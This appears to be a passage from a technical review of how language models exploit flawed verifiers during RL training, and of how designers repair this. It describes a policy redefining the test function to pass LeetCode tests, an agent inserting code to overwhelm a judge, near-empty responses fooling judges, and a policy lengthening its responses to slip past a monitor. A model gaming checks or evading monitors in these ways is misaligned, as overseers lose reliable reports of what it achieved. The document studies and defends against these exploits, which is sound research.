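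In the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments, fine-tuning the judge on tokens that had fooled it reduced the mean number of false positives during GRPO training from 655 to 42 over ten runs. It also prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. However, a new search found other tokens that the fine-tuned judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

With a brevity bonus, exploiting these remaining errors could earn more reward than an honest attempt. Suppose honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and have a brevity score of 0.2, while near-empty responses pass 31% of the time and have a brevity score of 1. Without a bonus, an honest attempt has the higher expected reward, at 0.40 against 0.31. With a gated bonus of α = 0.5, the near-empty response has the higher expected reward, at 0.465 against 0.44.

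Combining verifiers can reduce or increase false positives, depending on the rule. Many combinations use a model to recheck answers that a rule has rejected, and accept if either does. TinyV, one such system, raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per training step, but its developers did not report its false positive rate. Requiring both verifiers to accept has the opposite effect. If each accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, the results are:

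| Rule | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 10% |
| Accept if either accepts | 99% | 19% |
| Accept only if both accept | 81% | 1% |

Real judges make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second one removes fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

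A second check works best when it tests something the first does not. In reinforcement learning experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into the text it wrote. The code overwhelmed the model judge, which accepted wrong results. Adding a general style check to the verifier stopped the exploit. Because style was part of the verdict, an exploit that failed the check lost its basic reward. It would have kept that reward if style had only determined a gated bonus.

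Repairs to program tests can focus on the worst test suites. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 leakiest suites in Zhang's study removes about half of the reward that goes to wrong programs. But new tests can introduce errors. In Rajan's audit of software repair tasks, tests written by a language model were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the reference solution. A procedure that ran each proposed repair in a sandbox fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

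### Using a trusted checker in some training steps

A trusted checker may be impractical to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use is enough by alternating their exact arithmetic checker with a flawed one. When the flawed checker alone would have led to a plateau, using the exact one every tenth step kept the policy improving, though more slowly than with clean training. When the flawed checker alone would have caused a collapse, using the exact one every tenth step only slightly slowed the collapse, while using it every second step prevented it.

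In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed checker then accepted every response, so only the steps that used the exact checker provided a learning signal.

A gated brevity bonus could undo this repair. In the steps with the flawed checker, all verdicts would still be equal, but the bonus would give the responses different rewards, and GRPO would scale those differences up to full size. If the exact checker were used in one step out of ten, the other nine would train the policy to be brief whether or not its answers were right. A designer could avoid this without extra computation by giving the bonus only in steps that use the exact checker, although no one has tested this combination.

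### Penalizing or removing detected exploits

A designer can also leave the verifier unchanged and use a monitor to look for exploits among the accepted responses. *Steering RL Training*, an online research report, compares two ways to handle a flagged response. A penalty subtracts an amount equal to the correctness reward, while screening removes the response from the update.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems for 200 steps. Each prompt named the function that would run the tests, and the model could replace that function by defining its own version. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. In every run without an intervention, the model discovered the exploit, usually within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models exploited the tests in about 79% of evaluation responses.

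With a perfect monitor, the penalty and screening both nearly eliminated the exploit, with final hack rates of about 0% and 0.9% respectively. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole. Screening was weaker because it didn't discourage related behaviour. Responses that replaced the test function but also solved the problem still earned reward and became more common.

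Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate during training, but using it with a penalty kept hacking at 0%. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, one of three penalty runs learned the exploit. A model judge flagged 85% to 95% of the exploits but was right only about half the time overall. It gave some protection with a penalty, but two of three screening runs learned the exploit. It also harmed coding performance because it flagged many honest solutions.

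Adding a gated bonus would change the penalty needed. Suppose α is 0.5 and a very short exploit always passes, so it earns 1.5. A penalty of 1 leaves it with 0.5 even if the monitor catches it every time. An honest attempt with b = 0.2 and a 40% chance of success earns less, 0.44 on average.

| Treatment of the exploit, with a monitor that catches 90% | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Penalty of 1, no bonus | 0.10 |
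| Penalty of 1, gated bonus | 0.60 |
| Penalty of 1, and flagged responses lose the bonus | 0.15 |

The simplest remedy is to withdraw the bonus from every flagged response as well as subtract the penalty. *Steering RL Training* also warns that exploits must earn less on average than ordinary failed solutions, which still received a small format reward in its runs. If that reward were also conditional on correctness, failed solutions would lose it, so the penalty on exploits would have to be larger.

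The policy may also learn to evade the monitor. In one run, responses became much longer, and the judge missed more exploits in long responses. A brevity bonus would discourage the extra length.

Some methods adjust a response's advantage instead of its reward. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers found a direction in a model's activations associated with shortcuts and reduced the advantages of responses that scored high on it. One model's hack rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%.

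### Correcting updates with audits

If a verifier's random error rates are known, a designer can rescale its verdicts to recover the expected signal. This doesn't help against exploits, since the correction treats every accepted response alike. Moya and colleagues instead use audits, in which a trusted source labels some of the accepted responses as right or wrong. Their correction has four steps:

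1. Audit some accepted responses and pick out the wrong ones.
2. Calculate the change in the policy's weights that would make those wrong responses less likely fastest.
3. Remove the part of that change that would raise or lower the total acceptance rate.
4. Add what remains, multiplied by a strength λ, to the ordinary update.

The third step matters because correct and wrong responses share features. In one simulation, a correction that skipped this step initially made both kinds of response less likely. After this step, the correction does not affect the acceptance rate, to a first approximation. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, any probability that the correction takes from accepted wrong responses must then go to correct ones.

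Suppose an ordinary update would raise accepted wrong responses by 1.5 percentage points and correct ones by 0.5. If a correction moves 2 points from wrong to correct responses, accepted wrong responses instead fall by 0.5 points and correct ones rise by 2.5. Either way, acceptance rises by 2 points.

If h is the probability of an accepted wrong response, g is the gradient of the acceptance rate, and P removes the component of a vector that lies along g, the correction is −λP∇h. It makes accepted wrong responses less common outright when

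λ‖P∇h‖² > g·∇h

The left side is the strength of the correction, and the right side is the pressure that the verifier's reward puts on wrong responses. This result assumes the audits cover every wrong response the policy produces, although partial audits can work if they push the policy in a similar direction.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could pass by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted wrong ones and 40% rejected ones. The table shows results on new prompts after 20 rounds of training.

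| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With the correction, auditing every accepted response | – | 97.2% |
| With the correction, auditing a quarter of them | – | 95.2% |

Auditing half of the accepted responses also made correct responses more common and wrong ones less common. These are the strongest results for any of the repairs, but the setting was favourable. There was only one exploit, every prompt made it available, and the fine-tuning examples had already demonstrated it. Rare exploits are harder to catch. If 1% of 256 accepted responses are exploits and the audit covers a random quarter of responses, more than half of such batches will contain no audited exploit. Moya and colleagues give each audited error more weight to make up for those the audit missed, which keeps the correction right on average but makes individual updates noisy.

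With a gated brevity bonus, the ordinary update would push harder toward short exploits, so λ would have to be larger. The designer would also need to choose what the third step holds constant. If it held the total reward constant, correct answers could make up for the reward lost from exploits by getting shorter, without becoming more common. Holding the acceptance rate constant would avoid this. Moya and colleagues did not include a bonus, so neither version has been tried.

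### Step scores when the verifier rejects everything

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a different kind of gate. A second model scores each step of a solution, but only when the verifier rejects every response in a group. Such groups would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in one mathematics dataset.

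The method credits each step with its own score plus those of all later steps, so a step gets more credit when high-scoring steps follow it. It then normalizes these totals across the group and uses them as advantages. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy, calculated from its results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only, GRPO | 24.8% |
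| Step scores on every prompt | 21.7% |
| Step scores only when the verifier rejects every response (VeriGate) | 27.8% |
| Product of step scores as the whole reward | 10.0% |
| The same product, only when the verifier rejects every response | 26.7% |

For a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate raised the average benchmark score from 42.0% to 43.6%. The paper's headline gains of 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which a few low-scoring benchmarks dominate.

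The gate helped because the step scores were easier to exploit than the verifier. When Agrawal and colleagues used the product of step scores as the whole reward, the scores rose quickly while the number of correct answers hardly changed. The verifier was math-verify, which accepts few wrong mathematical answers.

VeriGate does nothing about wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the verifier rejects 15 of 16 responses and accepts one exploit, the verdicts are mixed, so the algorithm ignores the step scores and gives the exploit an advantage of 3.87. Extending the step scores to accepted answers might catch some exploits, but on harder datasets the scoring model also gave low scores to many correct solutions.

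### Changing who receives the bonus

The remaining repairs leave the basic reward unchanged and limit the damage from the bonus. The table compares their effects on the earlier group of two correct answers and six short exploits, all accepted by the verifier, using GRPO with the same brevity bonus.

| Repair | Advantage of correct answers | Advantage of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.73 | +0.58 |
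| Stricter check for the bonus, which rejects all six exploits | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| No bonus below a minimum length, with the exploits below it | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| The same minimum, after the exploits have grown to reach it | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Raise negative advantages of accepted answers to zero | 0 | +0.58 |
| Raise them to the smallest positive advantage in the group | +0.58 | +0.58 |

#### A stricter check for the bonus

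One option is to use two checks and a reward of V₁ + αV₂b, where b is the bonus. V₁ is the usual verifier's output, and V₂ is 1 only if the answer also passes a stricter check. An exploit that passes only the usual verifier earns 1 but gets no bonus.

Strict checks often reject correct answers, so using the stricter check for the whole reward would leave many correct answers unrewarded. On the general science questions discussed earlier, math-verify recognised only 47% of the correct answers. A model judge could instead decide the basic reward and math-verify the bonus, so that the other 53% of correct answers would still earn 1.

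The stricter check doesn't have to be perfect. If it passes a fraction r of accepted correct answers and a fraction k of exploits, it removes the exploits' advantage from the bonus when

k/r < b_honest/b_exploit

With brevity scores of 0.2 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.2, so a check with a recall of 0.47 must accept fewer than 9.4% of exploits. A rule that requires a matching answer should usually meet this limit for single symbols and empty responses, because they contain nothing to match.

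The main drawback of the stricter check is that it denies the bonus to some correct answers. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and equally long, but one uses notation that the check does not recognise. Only that response loses the bonus, and GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65, however small α is. Over time this would train the policy to use notation that the check accepts. Dr. GRPO would reduce the problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

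This repair also cannot remove an exploit's advantage over honest attempts if that advantage existed without a bonus. In the brevity example, an exploit that always passes still earns 1, while an honest attempt that succeeds 60% of the time earns at most 0.66 on average. The ten families of repairs that Gupta and Joshi list do not include a second check for the bonus alone, and no published training run appears to have tested one.

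#### A minimum length for the brevity bonus

A simpler rule to discourage near-empty responses gives no brevity bonus below a minimum length. A gentler version stops increasing the bonus at that length, so a shorter response gets no more than one at the minimum. The table compares the two rules on four responses that the verifier accepts, with a minimum of 200 tokens, a limit of 4,000 tokens and α = 0.3.

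| Response | Ordinary gated bonus | Bonus stops increasing below 200 tokens | No bonus below 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Correct, 150 tokens | 1.29 | 1.285 | 1.00 |
| Near-empty opener, 30 tokens | 1.30 | 1.285 | 1.00 |
| The same opener padded to 200 tokens | 1.285 | 1.285 | 1.285 |

The gentler version removes the incentive to keep shortening a response, but the opener still gets a higher reward than the long correct answer. The strict version gives no bonus below the minimum length, so the opener gets a lower reward than the long answer, at least until the policy learns to pad it. Padding might make the judge less likely to accept the opener, or it might have no effect. The strict version also denies the bonus to correct answers to easy questions, which may need only a few words. Varying the minimum by problem would deny the bonus to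 fewer of these answers.

Published designs come close to the gentler version. *Read Before You Use* (2026), a paper on models that work with images and text, bases its length penalty on the length of the reference answer and applies it whether or not the response is correct. If the reference answer has 10 words, a response of up to 20 words loses nothing, one of 30 words loses 0.25, and one of 40 or more loses 0.5. A five-word exploit therefore gains nothing over a correct answer of 18 words.

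*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) puts upper and lower limits on a brevity reward for correct answers. It applies the reward only to problems that the policy usually gets right, and reports much shorter responses with little loss of accuracy. But if the policy has learned an exploit for a hard problem, the verifier accepts most of its answers, so the problem looks easy and the brevity reward applies to it too. Neither paper tested its limits against exploits.

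#### No negative advantages for accepted answers

Vollmer raises any negative advantage of an accepted answer to zero, so that a length bonus cannot directly make long correct answers less likely. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) goes further and raises these advantages to the smallest positive advantage in the group. It also lowers any positive advantage of a rejected answer to zero.

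In the group of two correct answers and six exploits, this second version gives all eight responses the same advantage, so the bonus no longer favors exploits. When all accepted responses are correct and have only two distinct lengths, the bonus also no longer favors the shorter ones, so it may save fewer tokens.

Both versions also protect exploits, because the algorithm cannot distinguish wrong accepted answers from correct ones. This matters when the bonus would have discouraged the exploits. Suppose a group contains six correct answers that earn a format bonus and two badly formatted exploits that don't. GRPO gives the exploits an advantage of −1.73. Vollmer's rule raises it to 0, and the other rule raises it to +0.58, the same as for the correct answers. A format bonus could then no longer directly make these exploits less common, and the same would apply to a brevity bonus and long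 exploits.

Under either rule, the advantages in a group also no longer add up to zero. Training then makes sampled responses more likely on balance, which could reinforce whatever the policy already does.

These rules have had some testing with ordinary verifiers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* compares training accuracy with and without its clipping, and attributes accuracy losses under a length penalty partly to advantages with the wrong sign. Vollmer used the zero rule for three specialist models. The knowledge specialist's score on a mathematics competition rose from 12.1% to 33.3% in 18 steps, and the agentic specialist reached 18.2% after 20 steps. The code specialist trained for only two steps. The reasoning specialist had made a similar recovery without the zero rule, so these gains cannot be credited to the rule. Vollmer did not measure in any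 of the specialist runs whether the rule also preserved accepted wrong answers.
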